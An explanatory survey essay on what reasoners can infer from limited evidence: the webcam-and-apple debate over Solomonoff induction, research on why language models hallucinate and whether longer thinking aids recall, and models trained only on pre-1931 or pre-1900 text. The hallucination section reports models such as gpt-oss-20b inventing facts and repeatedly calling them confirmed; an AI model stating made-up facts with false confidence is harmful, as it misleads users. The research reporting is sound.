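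The blade of grass adds little. Its shape depends on its weight and stiffness, and the machine knows neither. The machine might infer a downward pull, but it could not separate the strength of the pull from the properties of the grass.

Several commenters looked for clues in the light instead. One suggested that the machine could infer the laws of electromagnetism from the light on the apple, and then infer relativity from those laws. Others hoped it would recognise the spectrum of a glowing body, which historically led to quantum theory. But a webcam records only three brightness values for each pixel, through red, green and blue filters, and titotal objected that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from these without knowing what the filters let through. A spectrograph, which splits light into its frequencies, could help a great deal, but it would add evidence that the webcam frames lack.

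titotal had also played a trick on readers. The apple and the grass in the post's illustrations came from computer graphics, and the software that produced them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. No reasoner could recover a law from the motion in those pictures if the law had played no part in producing it.

One commenter replied that even a computer-generated apple is evidence about the world of whoever made it. The machine could reason about what kinds of physics allow intelligent beings to exist and make such pictures. This is right in principle and in the spirit of Yudkowsky's simulated universes. But an animator can make an apple fall in any way, so the picture is very weak evidence about the physics.

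### The cost of connecting laws to pixels

The most interesting defence of Yudkowsky is based on counting bits. A commenter estimated that general relativity or quantum theory would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while an image can hold a couple of megabytes. Even a small frame of 640 × 480 pixels has 7.4 million bits before compression, compared with about 8,000 in a kilobyte. Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its program, so the frames seem to hold far more data than the machine would need to overcome the penalty for the length of a program encoding the laws.

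However, the laws of physics alone don't predict a single pixel. As another commenter pointed out, a hypothesis that predicts the image must also specify that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size, that the planet has apples, and how light turns into numbers in a file. The total length of the hypothesis is

laws + rules linking them to the pixels + details of the scene,

plus the bits needed to correct whatever it gets wrong. The commenter thought that everything after the laws would take up most of the length.

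The linking rules are a separate problem from finding patterns in the data. In the debate about decoding files of machine measurements, an engineer noted that somebody might find a slowly changing four-byte number at regular intervals and use it to compress the file, but still not know whether the number was a temperature or a distance. Real video is also hard to decode because most cameras compress it, so the raw file looks nothing like a grid of colours.

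Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives an extreme example. Writing the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite pattern, including a description of our universe if a finite one exists. A very short program prints the string, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies our position in the string, which takes about as many bits as describing the universe directly. Hutter therefore judges a theory of everything by its length plus the length of the instructions for locating the observer. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states the rule as minimising this sum.

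Locating the apple in our universe might take far fewer bits. Picking out one cubic metre and one second from the observable universe and its history takes only about 330 bits. That would be enough if a short program generated the entire history from a simple beginning. If chance events helped shape the history, the hypothesis may also have to specify their outcomes, and nobody knows how many bits that would take. Yudkowsky's defender guessed that a megabyte might cover the linking rules, but neither side calculated the figure.

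Hypotheses can also trade simple laws of the world against a simple link between the world and what an agent perceives. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes an imaginary agent called Cai that sees patches of colour and believes it is a tile in a grid of black, white and grey tiles. In one hypothesis, each colour always corresponds to the same shade, but the tiles' laws are complicated. In another, the only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but Cai sees grey tiles to its north as black. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen but predict different colours next.

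A reasoner needs some way to weigh the complexity of its laws against the complexity of the links between those laws and its observations, and *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that we might not get the balance right. The commenter who raised the problem guessed that, if each bit of complexity counted equally in both, a Solomonoff reasoner watching the apple would favour laws more complicated than Newton's but with simpler links to the pixels. Such laws might describe coloured patches on a screen, with no planet or camera.

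### Is general relativity simple?

titotal wrote that nothing in the frames gives a reason to consider general relativity when simpler physics explains them. A commenter objected that this treats Newton's theory as the default. Both theories predict the same fall, so only the prior can separate them, and it isn't obvious that Newton's has the shorter program. Einstein's equations take up one short line for someone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces. They may look complicated to us partly because we learn flat geometry first and take it for granted.

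titotal answered that a programmer simulating a falling apple would certainly not choose general relativity. The commenter replied that this confuses how long a theory is with how long it takes to run. Solomonoff's prior counts only the length of the program, and physicists similarly admire theories that are short to write down even when they are extremely hard to calculate with.

titotal eventually accepted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein did. Einstein already had good evidence that the speed of light is the same for every observer, and a theory of electromagnetism that fitted it, but a machine with three pictures has neither. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames and thought it might well be an overstatement. Little disagreement remains. General relativity may be a natural next step from physics already confirmed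 by experiment, but that doesn't help a machine that hasn't seen the experiments.

### A contest with a real file

Some readers wanted to know whether people could do anything like what the story's scientists do. *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) gave users of LessWrong, an online forum, two weeks to work out what process had generated an unexplained binary file. They worked together and found the answer in two days.

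One user recognised that every eight bytes formed a number in a standard computer format. Others noticed that many numbers came next to their own negatives, and the eventual winner saw that some were half of an earlier number. The file's 2,095 numbers turned out to come from three starting values and a short procedure:

1. Look at the next two unused numbers in the list, a and b.
2. If both are between −2 and 2, add ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the list, and count both numbers as used.
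3. Otherwise, add a/2 to the end and count only a as used.

The solvers reduced about 134,000 bits to a dozen lines of code, an impressive result for people with ordinary computers. But the organiser thought the puzzle was too easy. The solvers had hardly any linking rules to find, because the number format was familiar and the file recorded everything in the system. A camera, by contrast, records a small part of a much larger world.

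A follow-up, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length that took almost ten minutes to run. The organiser expected nobody to solve it, and wanted to show that people find it very hard to infer even fairly simple programs. A short law of nature may be just as hard to infer.

The early steps in the story, in which people discover that the message is a grid, are more realistic. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope sent a picture into space as a string of 1,679 bits. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the bits fit only two rectangles apart from a single line. Hutson (2023), in *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, describes a method for recovering the number and size of a message's dimensions by looking for order in its bits.

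### Generating, ranking and acting

Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and titotal comes from treating three achievements as one: thinking of a hypothesis, ranking it against rivals, and acting on it in a way that would fail if it were false.

Yudkowsky is probably right that a reasoner with enough computing power could generate general relativity as a hypothesis, since curved geometry is mathematics and can be invented without observations. The webcam could also provide a hint. One of the rival explanations that titotal lists, a camera in an accelerating spaceship, is close to Einstein's starting idea. He realised that someone in a closed room could not tell steady acceleration from gravity, because gravity makes everything fall at the same rate. A machine that saw two different objects fall at the same rate might reach the same idea.

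Computing power is a serious constraint, though. One commenter noted that a very compact program for drawing a three-dimensional scene takes about 64 bytes. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible programs of that length. If every atom in the observable universe tested a billion of them per second for 100 billion years, they would get through about 10¹⁰⁷, a negligible fraction. Blind search would have far less chance of finding a theory that takes up a kilobyte. The machine would have to explore mathematics selectively, as human mathematicians do, and nobody knows how quickly it would reach general relativity. If it had already worked through so much geometry, it might well have written down Einstein's equations before the first frame arrived, in which case the frames of the falling apple would have contributed little.

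titotal is right about ranking. Suppose general relativity, with everything needed to connect it to the picture, takes 1,000 bits more than a rule that things accelerate downwards. Its weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, of the rule's weight, and the apple's motion doesn't change that, because both predict the same fall. The deeper theory could catch up only if the same physics also shortened the description of the light, the grass and the rest of the scene, and nobody has shown that it would. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's sentence if "under direct consideration" means only that the theory is on the list. It does contradict the common impression that the machine would have good reason to believe it.

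How much the machine needs to know in order to act depends on the task. To catch the apple, it needs only a decent estimate of the apple's acceleration, and all the theories predict the same landing place. To put a satellite into orbit, it needs to know that gravity points towards the Earth's centre and weakens with height. Satellite navigation also needs relativity. The clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, mainly because gravity is weaker at that height, and light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. A machine that had only listed general relativity among countless other theories would have no reason to correct the clocks by this amount rather than another.

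Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story need more than the grids to escape. They first learn to communicate with the aliens, read their physics papers and learn from their experiments, and then send instructions to alien laboratories. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two concede that nobody can predict physics without running experiments.

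titotal likewise accepts that a real AI system would be nowhere near as restricted as the machine with the webcam. Language models start with the written results of centuries of experiments, and researchers have begun to test what models can infer about relativity from older texts alone. Listing theories also has a practical use long before anyone can rank them. A machine that had thought of both Newton's theory and Einstein's could calculate where their predictions differ, and would know to ask for a telescope pointed at Mercury instead of another frame of the apple.

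## Facts a language model never learned and facts it cannot recall

A language model learns from far more data than three frames of video, but no collection of text records everything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model always answered 2 or 3.

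More reasoning can correct the letter count but not the birthday. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, reliably finds one D by spelling the word out. A birthday is an arbitrary fact that can't be worked out this way, so a model that has never encountered the date can only guess.

Whether a fact is arbitrary can depend on what other information is available. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody could infer her lunch from what other people ate. But if she ate the same lunch there every day, a few earlier reports would be enough to predict it.

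### Estimating what the training text left out

Suppose a model learns from 10,000 documents that each state one arbitrary fact, and 2,000 of the facts appear in only one document. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents, here 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

This rate also estimates how much the model has missed. If we remove one document at random, its fact will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it occurs once, which happens 20% of the time. A new document from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the chance that its fact is new to the model is also about 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

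Kalai and Vempala showed how these gaps affect a calibrated model. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real documents about that often, on average. About 20% of new documents state facts that were not in the model's training data, so at least about 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements that were not in its training data either. Far more of these possible statements are false than true, because for every lunch somebody ate there are thousands that she didn't. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be wrong.

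In its simplest form, their theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents and miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For 10,000 documents the last term is 7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have a guaranteed error rate of at least 13%, if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. With a billion documents the last term almost disappears, and the guarantee comes close to the full 20%.

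This version guarantees almost nothing for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, which makes the third term alone 82 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues proved a version for models that answer questions, in which the corresponding term is only 2/364, or about half a percentage point. They also showed that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly the monofact rate, so the bound can't be much improved.

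Kalai and Vempala's proof relies on several assumptions:

- The documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- Each document states at most one fact, and everything it states is true.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- The training text doesn't make any unseen statement much more likely than the others.

Real training text contains mistakes and goes out of date, but this should only add to a model's errors. The last assumption matters most because it makes the facts arbitrary. When it doesn't hold, as with the woman who always eats the same lunch, a model can do better than the bound.

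In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with very simple language models and 10,000 samples of film facts. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from almost zero to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut errors by up to 40%. The repetition didn't teach the models any of the missing facts, but it made them overconfident about the repeated examples, so they produced familiar facts more often.

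### Guessing and declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala's argument that calibrated language models must hallucinate applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text, and not to every language model. A program that looked up answers in a correct database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. But it would be badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because real documents rarely say "I don't know".

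Developers can train models to decline in the same way, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, guessing can never lower the score. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is nine points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Following such a rule reduces the model's errors without teaching it any more birthdays.

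The monofact rate also fails to explain many mistakes. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, so a model can be calibrated without inventing references. Models have often invented them anyway, so something else must cause errors about facts that the training text did contain.

### Why longer thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply the data-processing inequality to a model that thinks without looking anything up. If A is the right answer, M the trained model and R its final reply, then

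I(A;R) ≤ I(A;M).

If a language model contains no information about someone's birthday, thinking can't add any. If all dates are equally likely, its answer has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however long it thinks. Sampling many answers and choosing the most common one doesn't help, because they all come from the same model.

Zhao and colleagues also tested 14 models, mostly from 2025, with increasing amounts of thinking and no outside sources. They used three sets of questions:

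- SimpleQA asks for single facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.
- FACTS Parametric covers matters that many people look up.
- FRAMES often requires several facts at once, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

Most models gained little or no accuracy from longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) at high effort as at low effort, but its scores barely changed on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES from low to medium effort and none from medium to high. Gemini 2.5 improved by more than six points on SimpleQA when its allowance grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest allowance had cut its reasoning short. Doubling the allowance to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

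Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking. On SimpleQA, their share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers had told these models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, and 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points, mostly because it replaced them with "I don't know". Longer thinking changed how often these models attempted an answer much more than how often they were right.

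One FRAMES question required naming the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, chose a game from 2014, and made up a villain for it, an alien ship called the Ark. Its reasoning at one point included 2022 as a possible date, which would have led to *Borderlands 2* and the correct answer, Handsome Jack. It rejected that date and then described the Ark as confirmed several times, relying only on memory.

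Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. They found that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared 17% of the way through its reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers typically appeared after more tokens than at low effort, but much more text followed them.

### Stored facts that a model cannot reach

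A model may have stored a fact during training and still fail to produce it when asked, so flat accuracy doesn't show that the models lacked the missing answers. The bound depends on I(A;M), the information the model contains about the answer, which accuracy alone can't measure.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test to separate the two problems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested 13 models as follows:

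1. With thinking off, they showed the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer. The model had to complete the sentence in one task and answer a question in the other. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored.
2. They removed the text and asked four questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk. They counted the fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.
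3. They repeated the four questions with thinking on.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking and 11 to 12% with it. Among the models built for thinking, turning it on recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, but only 5 to 15% of those that weren't stored, or up to 20% by another figure in the paper. Some of the recovered facts that were counted as not stored may have been stored facts that the test missed, and a model could have inferred others from related knowledge.

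Rarity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited. Models also had more trouble naming the band when given the club than naming the club when given the band. They did just as well in both directions when they could choose from a list, so they must have had some information about the answers they recognised but had failed to produce.

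The test probably makes the gap between storage and recall look larger than it is. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. The Wikipedia text, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. And because Wikipedia is the kind of source that developers put into training data, the 95 to 98% figure is weak evidence of how many facts the same models have stored from obscure reports or from a single mention in an old newspaper.

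Smaller models have much larger gaps in what they store. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that weren't stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 23% in the one with 27 billion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, recall rose by a roughly constant amount each time size doubled. Thinking longer could not have helped the smaller models recall facts they had never stored.

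### How thinking brings a fact back

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking helped with simple questions, such as where Oasis first played, at least as clearly as with complex ones. They looked for the reason, which isn't obvious because such simple questions have no steps to work through.

The researchers first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second question set, EntityQuestions. The filler contains no information about any answer, so the improvement must have come from what the model had already stored. The model does more calculation with each extra token it processes, which apparently helps it find the fact. Using the sentence only once helped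 less.

On SimpleQA, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. When the researchers gave the model many attempts at each question, no length of filler matched real thinking, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

Much of that content is related facts. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking off. The model again answered Birendra, but when they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

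The method is risky because the model may invent the intermediate facts it reasons from. The researchers collected 100 chains of reasoning for each question and checked the facts in them with a web search. On SimpleQA, chains whose facts were all correct led to the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. Among chains for the same question, the difference was smaller but still there. The researchers did not insert false facts into otherwise identical reasoning, so the comparison is good evidence that false facts lead to wrong answers but doesn't prove it.

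Keeping only the chains with correct facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. The selection depends on a web search, so some of the improvement comes from outside evidence, although the paper presents the selection as a better way to use a model's thinking.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can also learn falsehoods they invented in their own reasoning when developers train them further on that reasoning. On 39 multiple-choice questions that offered both the truth and a falsehood the model had invented, the model chose the truth 27 times before this training and 15 times after one round of it. It chose the falsehood 8 times before and 14 times after.

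### Turning thinking on and turning it up

The studies seem to disagree about whether thinking helps recall, but they mostly compared different amounts of thinking. Calderon and colleagues compared no thinking with a model's normal amount, while Zhao and colleagues, in their main experiments, compared some thinking with more. Zhao and colleagues also compared no thinking with a small amount, shown here as the percentage of questions answered correctly in each case.

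| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 18.3 |

GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled with an average of 477 tokens of thinking, while its share of wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. A greater willingness to answer can't explain both changes. It does explain part of the jump on FRAMES, where GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the questions when it didn't think first. GPT-5 gained little more from higher thinking settings.

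The two small Qwen models gained on FRAMES but not on SimpleQA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may contain too little information about SimpleQA's obscure facts. That is plausible, but a single answer can miss knowledge that a model rarely produces. Gekhman and colleagues gave the larger Qwen3-32B up to 100 attempts per question on their version of SimpleQA, and in some comparisons thinking nearly doubled the share of questions it answered correctly at least once.

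A cue can sometimes help a model recall a fact, as thinking can. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the answer to questions they had failed. With this cue, they answered about 60% of the questions that thinking also helped them answer, but only 27 to 34% of the others. The first token narrows the possible answers, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses. The difference between the groups still suggests that thinking and cues tend to help models recall the same stored facts.

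Training can also make recall easier. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to trivia questions, and its score on new trivia questions rose from 60% to 70%. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer without thinking and removed test questions about any fact in the training set. Accuracy still rose by a relative 27% or so, averaged over models and sets of questions, though again with no reliable gain on SimpleQA. If the facts are arbitrary, learning some of them doesn't help a model work out the others, so the training must mainly have improved access to what the models already contained.

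Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence by sampling 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions a model initially failed, training fixed about 52% of those whose samples included the right answer 9 to 16 times, but only 6 to 13% of those whose samples never included it.

### Newer models and models with search

Results from late 2026 show the same pattern. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on 150,001 facts. Raising its average thinking from 73 to 1,420 tokens increased the share it knew in Arabic by 4.6 percentage points. For the newer and smaller Gemma 4 12B, turning thinking on raised the share from 6.5 to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7% in English. About three quarters or more of the facts remained unknown in both languages.

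The strongest models answer many more factual questions correctly, but extra thinking still adds little. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall in several professional fields and penalises wrong guesses. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of the questions correctly at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 67% at maximum effort in the company's earlier results, so the new version added 12 points, while two increases in effort added 2. The scores don't show whether the new version had stored more facts or was better at recalling them.

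Longer thinking can also make an answer less complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked models about obscure topics that have more than one account. Thinking helped some leading models recall all the accounts, but in other cases a model treated one account as the consensus and left out another that it had given without thinking.

However, a model can think longer without guessing more. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of models designed mainly for Arabic, found that at high effort these models usually said they didn't know when they couldn't give the right answer. Most of the open models and two of the three leading commercial models in the comparison nearly always guessed.

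A model that can search is no longer limited to the knowledge in its weights. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require hard-to-find information. In one, the model had to name a 1980s animated film, given that whoever wrote a 2023 article about it shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from running more searches.

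## Models trained only on old texts

People can sometimes work out a scientific theory from facts they already have, which they can't do with a stranger's birthday. When Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, most of the measurements and mathematics he used were already in print. A language model trained only on older texts would have much of the same material but not his theory. Researchers have begun to build such models to see what they can infer.

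### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested giving a language model a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity. Hassabis regards this as a way to test general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in Nature.

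A more formal procedure, the Einstein Test, could cover any past breakthrough:

1. Developers submit the design of their system and the way they train it.
2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it, leaving out everything later.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to clues that seem important only in hindsight.
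4. The system may ask for experiments. The testers supply any result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained.
5. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

Einstein's success shows that the evidence of his time was enough for at least one reasoner. If a model trained on texts from that time failed to reach his conclusions, a lack of evidence at the time would be an unlikely explanation. Either the model couldn't extract what the texts contained, or Einstein knew something that they don't record.

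A pass would show that a machine could find the theory without having read it. The machine would have to pick the right equations from a long list of possibilities, but old texts could help it choose. Astronomers had measured the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit well before 1911, so a model could check its equations against a number from its training data. The machine that watched three frames of a falling apple had no such number. If the system had asked for new experiments, a pass would be weaker evidence of inference, because one of the results might have revealed the theory.

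The cutoff year affects how much of the work behind general relativity a model would have to do itself. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read both. It would still have to discover that curved geometry was the right mathematics and then find the equations, which took Einstein until November 1915. A model with a 1900 cutoff would need to find special relativity as well.

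The model might also find a reasonable alternative to the accepted theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that the physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shorten as they move through it, by just enough to hide the effect. A model that reached Lorentz's explanation would fail the test, although its answer would fit the experiment.

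Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest another use for such tests. Researchers could also ask AI systems to find the hidden laws of invented worlds. If the systems found those laws and rediscovered old theories, but found nothing comparable in today's physics, the remaining laws might be too complicated or too hard to test by experiment.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tests ordinary models instead of models trained only on old texts. It gives them landmark discoveries rewritten as puzzles without the technical terms. This allows researchers to test much stronger models, but a strong model may recognise the discovery behind the puzzle.

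### A model from 1930

In April, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented the largest model of its kind that its makers knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers chose that date because works from 1930 had just come out of copyright in the United States. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because writers in the 1920s discussed general relativity at length. Its makers suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the 1942 patent for photocopying.

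As a control, they also trained a "modern twin", which had the same design and used the same amount of computation but learned from web pages. Comparing the two models separates the effect of old text from the effect of small size. The twin scored higher on standard tests, partly because some questions were about things nobody knew in 1930. Leaving out those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and work with numbers.

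Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scanning causes part of the remaining gap. Text from before 1931 existed only on paper, and the usual scanning software makes many mistakes. In one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, it changed "Emerald City" to "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, training on such scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on AI models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

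To see how well talkie anticipates the future, its makers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. They measured the surprise of each description as

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes,

where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the text, and a byte is roughly one character. If two descriptions are each 100 characters long and one scores 0.1 higher, the model gives it about a thousandth of the probability, because the difference comes to ten bits. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

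This curve is hard to interpret. Some of the surprise comes from arbitrary facts that no reader in 1930 could have inferred, such as the name of a future president, and some comes from developments that a good forecaster might have expected, such as more air travel. The model had also learned some facts from after its cutoff, which may have made the 1930s and 1940s look more predictable than they were.

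Levine and colleagues describe models trained only on old texts as free of contamination by construction, but they report that one such model, talkie, isn't. They had filtered its training text for anachronisms, yet it could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These facts had entered the training text through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. 张 adds that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

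Teaching talkie to hold a conversation created another way for modern material to leak in. Its makers took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. But they then used one modern Claude model to score talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of websites.

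The Python test is less exposed to leaks, because little about a modern programming language is likely to appear in old books. The researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions as examples and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, though larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as one that added two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

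In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which produced the function that decodes the message. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the right answer differs from the example by only one character, so Talkie could easily have found it by luck in 100 attempts.

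In April they planned to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Machina Mirabilis and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity.

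张 reports that Hla described phenomena that physicists could already observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Light can do this only if its frequency is high enough, regardless of its brightness. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a closed lift, in which nobody could tell steady acceleration from gravity.

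In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model wrote that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea, but the model didn't develop it. Most of its attempts failed. It wrote plausible sentences about physics that imitated the old books it was trained on, but didn't connect the phenomena.

Even the good answer is weak evidence of discovery. Isaac Newton thought light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his view, so the model could have borrowed the idea. The prompt also helped considerably. If physicists in 1900 knew of 1,000 puzzling observations and only one led to the new theory, pointing to the right one supplies about ten bits of information. Mentioning the lift supplies even more, because connecting acceleration with gravity was one of Einstein's main achievements.

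### Good predictions without a law of gravity

Simulated data avoid scanning errors and leaks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used such data to test whether a model that predicts well also finds the law behind its predictions. The researchers used Newton's laws to generate the paths of planets around many different suns, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. It predicted accurately even for solar systems it had not seen.

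They next trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point. If the transformer had learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough to work out the rest, but it predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

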